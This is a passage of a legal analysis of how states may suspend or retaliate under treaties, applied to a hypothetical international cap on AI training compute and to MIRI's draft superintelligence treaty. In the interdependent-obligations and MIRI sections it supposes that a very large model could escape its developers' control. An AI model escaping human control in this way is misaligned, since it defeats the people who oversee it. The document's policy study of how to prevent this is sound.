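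In *Treaties in Limbo*, published in the Fordham International Law Journal, Caroline Zisette argues that the American countermeasures added to the loss of transparency. They did reduce what Russia could learn about American forces, though the published totals softened the effect. They did not reduce what the United States knew about Russia, because Russia had already stopped sending that information. Zisette also criticises the Vienna Convention for containing little about how long a suspension may last.

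New START expired on 5 February 2026, which made the countermeasures pointless because there was nothing left to withhold. Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both countries observe the limits informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and that on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead.

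The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) repeated the claim of material breach and declared both sides free of any obligations under the treaty. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did, but this is only a political commitment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, though it considers this highly unlikely.

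The United States, Russia and China agreed at their Shenzhen summit in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters noted that the statement gave no timetable for the dialogue.

### Conventional forces in Europe

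The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons held by NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. Russia wanted an updated version, signed in 1999, to enter into force, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty, citing exceptional circumstances affecting its security. The suspension took effect that December.

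Russia's legal basis was doubtful. After Putin first raised the idea of suspending in April 2007, lawyers considered several grounds in Opinio Juris' *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty*. They thought material breach was the most likely, but the American missile defences that Russia objected to did not obviously violate the CFE treaty. Russia's best argument was probably that the treaty allowed withdrawal on 150 days' notice, and that a state entitled to leave may take the milder step of suspending on the same terms. Russia did give that notice, but a state that withdraws also loses its rights under the treaty, and Russia continued to receive data from NATO countries for almost four years.

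In November 2011 the United States stopped sending Russia data and accepting Russian inspections under the treaty. It kept meeting its obligations to the other parties, said it would not exceed the treaty's limits, and offered to resume full implementation if Russia did. These are the features of a countermeasure. Other NATO members took similar steps. Russia did not resume implementation, and it withdrew under the treaty's withdrawal clause on 7 November 2023.

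NATO announced the same day that its members that were parties to the treaty would suspend it. Sullivan justified the American suspension by saying that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party, had fundamentally altered the circumstances and transformed the remaining parties' obligations. Eight months earlier, the United States had rejected a similar argument from Russia over New START. The American position was stronger because the treaty's main purpose was to balance NATO's forces against those of Moscow and its allies, and the United States had not caused the change by breaking the law. Still, governments are more willing to accept this ground when they use it themselves.

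### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and accused the United States of several violations, including installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles.

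On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia complied. The United States suspended them on 2 February 2019 and at the same time gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations too.

The United States had a sound legal ground if it was right about the missile's range. The treaty's whole purpose was to ban certain missiles, so deploying one would be a material breach on any reading. Russia Matters, a website of Harvard's Belfer Center, contrasts this with New START, where Russia blocked inspections but did not clearly exceed the limits on weapons. The alleged missile violation was more serious, but refusing inspections can also be a material breach. After more than four years of argument about the missile, 60 days' notice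 was probably reasonable under customary law.

The suspension let the United States begin making parts for missiles that the treaty still formally banned, months before the withdrawal took effect. A could cite this as a precedent for exceeding the training cap while the cap is suspended, although the United States had no plans to resume the treaty. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019 without Russia admitting a violation. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

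### The Indus Waters Treaty

The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India controls the three eastern rivers. The three western rivers go mostly to Pakistan, but India may build certain hydroelectric plants on them. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 23 April, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

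"Abeyance" is not a term in the Vienna Convention, to which neither country is a party. The Indus Waters Treaty does not provide for suspension and stays in force until the two governments end it by another treaty. In its formal letter to Pakistan, India argued that population growth and the need for clean energy had changed the circumstances, that terrorism had prevented India from using its rights in full, and that Pakistan had broken the treaty by refusing to renegotiate it.

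The first argument is hard to fit into Article 62, because population growth over 65 years was foreseeable and did not obviously change India's duties radically. The complaint about terrorism has the same weakness as Hungary's complaints about other treaties in the Danube case, because supporting an armed group would violate international law but not a treaty about rivers. That complaint fits countermeasures better, since India's stated condition was that Pakistan stop a violation, and a countermeasure may affect an unrelated treaty. But India, which acted within a day of the attack, would have to prove that the attack, or support for the attackers, was attributable to Pakistan and that its own response was proportionate.

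India has so far mainly withheld information and cooperation, including river data and meetings of the joint commission. It lacks the storage to hold back much of the western rivers' water quickly. If it built that storage and used it to cut Pakistan's supply, this would closely resemble Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube and would be far harder to justify.

Arbitrators were already hearing a dispute about Indian hydroelectric plants when India made its announcement. On 27 June 2025 they held unanimously that the treaty did not allow either state to halt ongoing proceedings by placing it in abeyance. The International Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 1972, in the aviation dispute between India and Pakistan. In August 2025 the arbitrators issued a further award on the design of the plants, holding that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted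 use.

Neither ruling decided whether India had a valid excuse for not performing its other obligations. India rejects both rulings, arguing that Pakistan had no right to have the tribunal set up, and it still holds the treaty in abeyance.

### Ukraine and the mine ban

Ukraine joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia did not, and it has used such mines in the current war. On 17 July 2025 Ukraine suspended the convention. It could not withdraw immediately, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which were at peace, were able to leave under the ordinary rules.

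Switzerland and several other states objected that the convention did not allow suspension during an armed conflict. A meeting of the parties agreed with the objection in December 2025 and called on Ukraine to keep cooperating as a party, but it could not enforce its view.

In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, examines Ukraine's possible legal grounds for the suspension. Ukraine could not invoke material breach because Russia had never joined the convention. Even if Russia had joined, the exception for humanitarian provisions would probably have prevented suspension. Kolb accepts the argument that a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend, but says suspension must then meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it would have to wait until the end of the war.

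The remaining ground was a fundamental change of circumstances, which Ukraine seems to have invoked. Kolb thinks one could argue that Ukraine agreed to the ban on the assumption that it would not have to fight an invader that used mines. But the parties promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and their rule on withdrawal in wartime suggests that they had thought about war. Kolb is quite unsure that the argument would succeed, and notes that no international tribunal has found such a change since the Vienna Convention entered into force. In any case, Ukraine would have had to consult the other parties first, so he concludes that Ukraine remains bound for now.

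### What do these cases have in common?

| State and year | Ground it gave | What it withheld | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, CFE, 2007 | Exceptional circumstances | The whole treaty | NATO did not ratify the updated version, and Russia left in 2023 |
| United States, CFE, 2011 | Russia's failure to perform | Data and inspections, towards Russia only | Russia did not resume |
| United States, INF, 2019 | Material breach | The missile ban | The treaty ended six months later |
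| Russia, New START, 2023 | Material breach and changed circumstances | Inspections, data, notifications and meetings | Russia never resumed, and the treaty expired |
| United States, New START, 2023 | Countermeasures | Data, notifications, inspections and telemetry | Russia did not resume |
| United States and NATO allies, CFE, 2023 | Changed circumstances, in the American statement | The whole treaty | Russia had already left |
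| India, Indus Waters, 2025 | Changed circumstances, terrorism and breach | Data, meetings and other cooperation | Pakistan continued with arbitration |
| Ukraine, mine ban, 2025 | Changed circumstances | The whole convention | The other parties rejected the suspension |

Governments invoked changed circumstances more often than any other ground, even though it has the worst record before tribunals. It appeals to states because they do not have to prove that anyone broke the treaty, and they can include grievances about a war or a rival's general policy. The New START dispute is the only one in which a government clearly chose countermeasures, explained how it met the conditions for them and specified which obligations it would continue to perform.

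Where a treaty had a working verification system, states usually withheld information and access first and kept observing the treaty's central limits. Russia's CFE suspension is the main exception. The United States had no such option under the INF Treaty, because inspections had ended in 2001 and little remained to suspend except the ban itself. Withholding information first makes legal sense because a data exchange is easier to resume than a weapons limit, and it costs a government less than an arms race would.

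None of these measures brought the other side back into compliance. In the best-known success, the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, the United States used retorsion, and Gorbachev's change of policy accounted for much of the result.

Five treaties are too few to support a success rate, and they are not a random sample. A countermeasure that works quickly, or a threat that makes one unnecessary, attracts much less attention than the collapse of a nuclear treaty. In the 1978 aviation dispute, for example, France agreed to arbitrate before the American order against Air France took effect. Russia was also the adversary in four of the five cases, and three of the suspensions in those cases came after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Any data exchange was unlikely to matter more to Russia than that war. It is also impossible to know whether Russia would have built up its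 forces sooner if the United States had suspended New START in 2023 instead of holding both countries to its limits.

The usual order of withholding would be riskier for A than it was for the United States. After inspections stopped, the United States could still use satellites and other intelligence to determine with high confidence that Russia had not greatly exceeded the New START limits. A could learn far less from satellites about what B's chips were doing. If A and B both stopped declarations and inspections, the cap might remain legally binding while neither government could tell whether the other was observing it. A could reduce this risk by withholding only some of its data or inspections, while continuing to offer B full access in return for the same.

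## Who may respond when many states are parties?

Suppose eight more states, C to J, join the example agreement. Each of the ten parties promises the others to stay under the training cap. Each sends quarterly declarations to the other nine and allows up to 12 inspections a year, which any other party may request. If B breaks the cap, A can no longer treat this as a dispute between two states, because C to J have kept their promises and A must still keep its promises to them.

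Article 60(2) of the Vienna Convention covers material breaches of treaties with more than two parties. The nine states other than B may suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree, either in their relations with B or among all ten. B has no vote, but a single ally of B among the nine can block the decision. If the nine suspended the whole treaty only in their relations with B, B would no longer owe the cap to anyone, while the nine would still owe it to each other.

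A party "specially affected" by the breach may act without the others, but only by suspending the treaty between itself and B. Article 60 does not define the phrase, but the ILC Articles use similar words, and their commentary gives the example of illegal pollution at sea that closes one country's coastal fisheries. A would probably be specially affected if B's army used the oversized model to attack A's power grid. It is less clear that A would qualify just because B is its main military rival.

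Under Article 60(2)(c), any party except the one in breach may suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", and so in its relations with every other party. It may do so only if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party". A state acting alone may never terminate the treaty for everyone.

### Interdependent obligations

The right of any party to suspend a treaty on its own goes back to a classification that Fitzmaurice (1957) proposed in *Report on the Law of Treaties*. Some treaties with many parties work as exchanges between pairs of states, as when governments grant privileges to each other's diplomats. If one government withholds the privileges, the other can do the same without involving anyone else. Other obligations are interdependent, which means they make sense only if all the parties perform them. A state that agrees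 to scrap its battleships, for example, does so because the others are scrapping theirs. Fitzmaurice called a third kind "integral". These obligations, such as the duty not to commit genocide, bind each state whatever the others do, so one state's breach never justifies another's.

Disarmament treaties became the standard example of interdependence because a party that keeps its promise to disarm may be unable to defend itself against one that rearms. If it rearms in response, it also breaks its promise to all the other parties. The Commission therefore decided in 1966 that any party to such a treaty must be able to suspend it without first getting the others' agreement.

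The training cap is an interdependent obligation if the parties agreed to it mainly because they fear each other. But they may also believe that a very large model could escape its developers' control. In that case, A's restraint would protect everyone even if B cheated, since one dangerous model is better than two. The cap would then look more like an integral obligation. Most governments would probably have both reasons. A's argument that Article 60(2)(c) still applies is the stronger one, because a secret model in B changes the risks of restraint for every party, whatever else the cap is for. B might reply that J's position has hardly changed because J has no large clusters. That should not matter, since the test concerns the treaty's character, not each party's capacity. Still, the boundaries of the category are uncertain, and Urs (2024) calls it elusive in *The elusiveness of 'interdependent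 obligations' and the invocation of responsibility*.

The ILC Articles use a similar test to decide who may take countermeasures. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it individually, if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of all the states owed the obligation. The commentary gives the example of a party to the Antarctic Treaty that claims sovereignty over an unclaimed area. All the other parties are injured, although none has lost territory.

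A run of 3 x 10^27 operations would probably injure all nine of B's treaty partners in this sense, so each could take countermeasures. A minor breach, such as a declaration made a week late, might injure none of them, because B owes the declaration to the whole group and the delay does not radically change anyone's position. When the treaty had only two parties, A could answer a late declaration with a small countermeasure because B owed the declaration to A alone. Some duties in a treaty with many parties still run between two states. If B turns away A's inspectors, for example, it breaks a duty it owes to A individually.

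### Exceeding a shared cap

Suppose that A answers B's run by training its own model with 3 x 10^27 operations, and calls this a countermeasure. That claim would be doubtful even between two states, mainly because A could not undo the run. With ten parties, it is also doubtful because a countermeasure excuses a state only towards the wrongdoer, and A cannot exceed the cap towards B alone. Even if B's breach excused the run towards B, A would have broken its promise to the eight states that complied.

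A would then be in much the same position as B. Each of the eight could demand that A delete its model, and could take countermeasures if A refused. A could ask for their consent beforehand, but it would need all eight to agree, because consent excuses conduct only towards the state that gives it.

Declarations and inspections are easier to withhold from one state.

| A's response to B's run | Towards B | Towards C to J |
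|---|---|---|
| Stop sending B its declarations | Lawful if it meets the conditions for countermeasures | No breach |
| Turn away B's inspectors | Lawful if it meets the same conditions | No breach |
| Turn away everyone's inspectors | Lawful if it meets the same conditions | Breach |
| Exceed the cap as a countermeasure | Probably unlawful | Breach |
| Exceed the cap after suspending it under Article 60(2)(c) | Lawful if the suspension is valid | Lawful if the suspension is valid |

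The United States respected this difference under the CFE treaty in 2011, when it stopped sending data to Russia but said it would stay within the limits on weapons. Chatham House mentions that Poland later suspended the same treaty towards Belarus over Belarus's support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Poland could withhold data from Belarus alone, but exceeding the limit on tanks would have affected the other parties too.

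Withholding data only from B also leaves the other eight states able to check on A, so the cap can still be verified, which might not be possible if A and B were the only parties. But B may feel less pressure, particularly if one of the eight is friendly to B and passes A's declarations on to it.

If all nine injured states turned away B's inspectors, B would lose every inspection it could have requested. The refusals could be excessive in total even if each was proportionate on its own. A 2000 draft of the ILC Articles would have required states taking countermeasures together to cooperate in staying within the limits, but the final Articles have no such rule.

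If A wants to exceed the cap, it therefore needs Article 60(2)(c). If it suspended the cap towards all nine, it would no longer owe the cap to anyone, so its run would not be a breach. But A would have to notify every party, and if any of them objected, the Convention's procedure would require A to seek a peaceful solution before suspending the cap. The International Law Commission recognised in 1966 that such efforts might end in deadlock. Each government would then have to judge for itself what good faith required, which gives A some room to proceed but no assurance that a court would agree.

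### How one breach could free all ten parties

Ten parties form 45 pairs, and the cap applies within each pair. If A suspends the cap, it stops applying in the nine pairs that include A. It still applies in the other 36, so B and C each owe the cap to eight states.

A's new training run gives C no ground to suspend, because A had validly suspended the cap and so did not breach it. C may still suspend in response to B's original run, which gave each of the nine other parties that right, unless C has acquiesced in the breach. If C suspends too, 28 pairs of states still owe each other the cap, and after D suspends there are 21. Once eight states have suspended, the only pair left is J and B, the state that committed the breach. If J then suspends, one violation will have freed all ten parties.

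Each suspension would also give the remaining parties more reason to suspend. Once A suspends, C has to consider A's models as well as B's, and by the time J decides, eight other states may be lawfully training above the cap. Article 60 does not require a party to consider this effect before it suspends.

However, states do not always use this freedom. NATO members that were parties to the CFE treaty kept applying it among themselves for almost 16 years after Russia suspended it in 2007. For most of that time, few of them wanted more tanks, whereas AI companies in several of the ten countries would probably want larger models immediately. A could reduce the danger by suspending only the cap and continuing to send declarations and admit inspectors, so the others could see how far above the cap it had gone.

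### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Suppose B turns away A's inspectors and C wants to respond. B owed that inspection to A, so C might not count as an injured state. C can still make a legal claim under Article 48 of the ILC Articles if the inspections protect a collective interest of the parties, as they surely do. (Lawyers call such duties *erga omnes partes*, owed to all the parties.) C may demand that B stop the breach and make reparation to A. The International Court of Justice has accepted claims by uninjured states. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, although the alleged victims had no connection with The Gambia.

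Whether C may also take countermeasures is much more controversial. In 1986 the court held that Nicaragua's alleged acts against its neighbours could not justify countermeasures by the United States. Chatham House points out that the court may have been referring only to the American measures in that case, many of which involved force.

Crawford's 2000 draft would have let any state take countermeasures against serious breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole. China and Cuba wanted to delete the provision. Israel warned that it would rival existing mechanisms such as the UN Security Council, and the United Kingdom called such measures "potentially highly destabilizing of treaty relations". The Commission took a British suggestion instead, and Article 54 leaves open the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" without specifying whether these include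 countermeasures. Christian Tams, a German international lawyer, later argued that most governments would have accepted Crawford's draft.

The Commission had found only a handful of examples. In one, in 1998, European governments banned Yugoslav airlines over the repression in Kosovo. Britain's aviation agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, which the British government at first planned to give. It then banned the flights immediately, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on notice. Dawidowicz (2017), in *Third-Party Countermeasures in State Practice*, argues that far more practice already existed in 2001 than the Commission identified. In *Third-Party Countermeasures and Safeguards against Abuse* (2017), he concludes that third-party countermeasures are lawful if they are strictly limited.

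Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced the largest set of examples. The EU, the other G7 members and several more countries froze Russian assets, restricted trade and closed their airspace to Russian airlines. Russia had attacked none of them, so they were not injured in the sense of Article 42, and some of the measures would normally break obligations owed to Russia. A research paper by the EU's diplomatic service described the EU's sanctions as countermeasures in the general interest, and an Italian court called them "real countermeasures".

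But most governments avoided the word "countermeasures". Some do not think that freezing a state's assets breaks international law, and others could rely on the security exceptions in trade agreements. If a government believes its conduct is lawful anyway, that conduct is poor evidence of a customary right to take countermeasures. France, for instance, takes part in the EU's sanctions but says it does not recognise collective countermeasures. The EU also avoided the hardest question, whether it could lawfully use Russia's frozen central bank reserves, when its leaders chose in December 2025 to fund a loan to Ukraine by borrowing on the markets instead.

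Estonia, Ireland, Poland and Costa Rica have supported countermeasures by uninjured states in their statements on cyber operations, according to Chatham House. Canada has found too little state practice to conclude that they are lawful, while Denmark, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have left the question open. Russia, China, Iran and Brazil object to them. Chatham House concludes that customary law does not yet permit them but is moving toward doing so.

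That conclusion fits the evidence better than Dawidowicz's, because so few of the governments involved have claimed the right. It was still a reasonable summary of the law at the start of 2026. Even the states that support the right might not extend it to C, because Ireland and Poland had in mind violations of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression, and turning away an inspector does not violate a norm of that kind. C should therefore limit itself to a formal claim and retorsion unless B's refusal is serious enough to injure every party.

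### Helping an injured state

C could instead help A with A's own countermeasures. In *The Countermeasures of Others*, Jackson and Paddeu distinguish several kinds of help, including lending staff, acting jointly and giving other assistance. They also consider what they call proxy countermeasures, in which one state acts at the request and on behalf of another.

Suppose C has promised B deliveries of chips under a separate trade agreement, and A asks C to stop them. If C is not injured, stopping them would be a proxy countermeasure, and Jackson and Paddeu find no basis for that in international law. A may withhold what it owes B, but that right does not let it release C from C's own promises. Estonia has compared countermeasures to self-defence, in which allies may fight for a state under attack. However, the UN Charter expressly recognises collective self-defence, and no treaty or established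 custom does the same for countermeasures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Proxy Countermeasures in International Law* finds no state practice of proxy countermeasures, and only a few writers since the 1880s who have considered them.

The EU has nonetheless created a procedure that may depend on it. Since December 2023, its Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed a joint response when a foreign government uses economic pressure against a single member, as China did when it cut trade with Lithuania over Taiwan. All the members would apply the EU's tariffs or other measures, though only one might be injured. Jackson and Paddeu (2025), in *'To deter and counteract economic coercion'*, examine four possible legal bases for the other members' conduct and conclude that some of the measures the EU has in mind cannot be justified on any of them. The EU had not used the instrument when they wrote. In January 2026, France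 called for its use after President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

C has a stronger legal position if its help breaches no obligation to B. It could give A satellite images of B's data centres, pay for A's analysts or lend it equipment. Jackson and Paddeu think it plausible that such help is lawful, though they see objections of principle. Chatham House is more confident, reasoning that a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so C cannot be complicit in a wrongful act by assisting with it.

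If A's countermeasure is unlawful, for example because the suspected run never took place, A is responsible even if it made an honest mistake. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, C is responsible for assisting only if it knew the circumstances that made A's measure wrongful. Chatham House interprets knowing as being nearly certain or deliberately ignoring the evidence. If C shared A's 70% estimate and had no reason to think the estimate dishonest, C would probably not be responsible.

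## What can an AI treaty settle in advance?

Most of A's legal uncertainty comes from general rules that A and B could have replaced when they wrote their treaty. Under Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over the ordinary rules on material breach. Under Article 55 of the ILC Articles, special rules also take precedence over the ordinary rules on countermeasures. A and B could therefore agree that only a run more than 5% over the cap is a material breach. They could also promise never to stop inspections, whatever the other side does. *Countermeasures* confirms that neither state could then withhold an inspection as a countermeasure.

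However, under Article 53 of the Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, when states concluded it.

Drafters should also make clear whether a clause on breach replaces the general rules or adds to them. A special rule normally replaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties intended it to. Suppose the agreement let A refuse half of B's inspections after a breach and contained nothing else on the subject. B would argue that half was the maximum, and A would argue that it could still refuse the rest as a countermeasure.

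### Retaliation by permission in the WTO

WTO members have agreed not to decide for themselves whether another member has broken the trade rules. A member with a complaint must win a ruling from a panel and then give the other side time to comply. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation must be "equivalent" to the harm, and an arbitrator fixes the amount if the two sides disagree. The members then grant permission unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it.

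A dispute about Spanish olives shows how this works. The United States imposed duties on the olives in 2018, and exports to the United States fell from $67 million in 2017 to $27 million in 2019 (Fortune, 2021). The EU complained to the WTO in 2019, and a panel ruled against the United States in November 2021. The United States still did not comply. On 29 October 2025 an arbitrator capped EU retaliation at $13.64 million a year (Kanth, 2025). The US trade office, USTR, had argued for zero, or at most $6.15 million. The arbitrator also set a method for calculating retaliation if the United States applied the measure to other European farm products (WTO, 2025). WTO members authorized the retaliation on 19 December (WTO, 2025).

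The procedure settled the size of the response, which the general rules leave vague, but it took almost seven years, and the EU received nothing for the sales its growers lost in the meantime. A large economy that wants to keep a duty can easily afford $13.64 million a year.

Larger awards have had more effect. In 2019 an arbitrator let the United States retaliate against European subsidies for Airbus with measures worth about $7.5 billion a year, according to Scoop's *Arbitrator issues decision in Airbus subsidy dispute*. The EU won a similar right to retaliate against US subsidies for Boeing a year later, and in 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs.

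The WTO's dispute settlement system now works only in part. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A losing state can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time on 24 November 2026, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never accepted. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026 ended without agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

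An AI treaty would need a much faster procedure, since a company can train a model above the cap in 90 days. It would also need to prevent any single party from blocking the appointment of decision-makers.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

Under the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its nuclear programme and other governments lifted sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, but the UN Security Council gave its provisions on UN sanctions legal force in Resolution 2231.

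A government with a complaint took it first to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it, and then to the foreign ministers, who had another 15. It could also ask three advisers for a non-binding opinion, which the commission had five days to consider. If the government was still dissatisfied and believed the problem was "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments and notify the Security Council.

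The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but here it could only veto the resolution that would have kept the old ones lifted. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with their vetoes. The process could take as little as 65 days.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it. A year later Iran began exceeding the limits in stages, citing the American withdrawal and the clause on non-performance. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, against an agreed limit of 3.67%. The United States tried to bring back the sanctions in 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members did not accept that it still had the right to do so after leaving.

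France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. The Council did not agree to extend the relief, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid, arguing in part that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves.

Sanctions returned automatically and on schedule, but this did not bring Iran back to the limits, and two permanent members of the Council refused to recognise the return. The result was easier to dispute because the text did not require independent confirmation of "significant non-performance" or define when a government lost the right to complain through its own conduct.

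A similar clause would remove much of A's risk in acting on a 70% suspicion, because A's own assessment would be enough. But B would have the same freedom and could use an invented complaint to stop performing its obligations.

### Leaving for "supreme interests"

Many arms control treaties, including New START, let a party leave to protect its "supreme interests". The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months. The leaving state has to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision, but it decides for itself how important they are.

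A could use a clause that allows withdrawal over extraordinary events without proving that B had done anything wrong. A 70% chance that a rival is secretly training an oversized model would plausibly count as such an event. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets A leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it, and A must give at least 12 months' notice.

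A notice period gives the other parties time to persuade the leaving state to stay or to prepare for its withdrawal. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia called this a mistake but could not prevent it. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal after 89 days, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. An AI treaty should therefore require a state that suspends its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

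### The draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed published text on responding to breaches of an AI treaty. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. The latest version dates from November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to it. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, one thousandth of the cap in the example agreement. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach that limit in about seven hours.

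Under Article XI of the draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the complaining state can take it to an Executive Council, which may order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

The Council may also order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Each country has to accept at most 20 of these a year. The host must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The searches would make it harder to remove chips, but a company could still send out a one-terabyte model over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. The treaty would therefore also need to let inspectors monitor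 or disconnect the site's network cables.

A more serious problem is that the Council acts only by consensus, so either of its first members, the United States and China, could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a council of 15 members that approved inspections by majority vote. The newer version is more realistic about what the two governments might accept, but its procedure is least useful when one of them is accused of a violation, which is the case that would matter most.

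The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, has a better rule. If one party requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This doesn't guarantee that governments will request one, and none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Under Article XV of the draft, a party may withdraw for "supreme interests" on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that wanted to leave to build larger models would have little reason to comply. But its refusal would be easy to prove and would warn the other parties months before the withdrawal took effect.

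### Can a treaty authorise an attack on a data centre?

Article XII of the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop.

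The parties to an AI treaty can lawfully agree to some responses in advance. If state B consents in the treaty to cyber operations that interrupt forbidden training without amounting to force, state A does not need the law of countermeasures to justify such an operation. The clause would remove doubts about whether A may act secretly or without notice.

A military strike cannot be justified as a countermeasure, because the UN Charter bans the use of force and no countermeasure may involve it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments accept that a state may act just before an attack. The classic test comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. He wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of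 means".

Article XII of the draft lets a state act when forbidden training is imminent, even if no attack is. Article II requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained an ordinary commercial model with 2 x 10^24 operations could therefore expose its country to a military strike.

Supporters reply that nobody could defend themselves against a hostile superintelligence once it existed, so the last chance to act is before then. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that states judging whether an attack is imminent should consider its likely scale and whether they will have another opportunity to stop it. But his proposal concerns an expected armed attack, while MIRI mainly worries about an accident in which developers lose control of a system that no government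 meant to use as a weapon. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance but concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat "in the style of a hostile state".

The draft's precedents show that governments sometimes use force against dangerous technology, but they don't show that the law allows it. Its examples include the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

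Consent is a better argument than self-defence, because a state may invite foreign forces onto its territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But the Union's Assembly makes that decision, whereas Article XII lets each party decide for itself. Many lawyers also doubt that advance consent remains valid if the government objects at the time of the strike. Article XII also covers countries that never joined the agreement, against which the argument fails completely, and countries that have withdrawn and no longer consent.

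If a court found that Article XII authorised aggression, the whole treaty would be void, including its training limits and inspections, because the Vienna Convention does not let a court remove only the clause that conflicts with a peremptory norm. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading Article XII as allowing force only where the UN Charter already does, which would give the parties no new right to use force.

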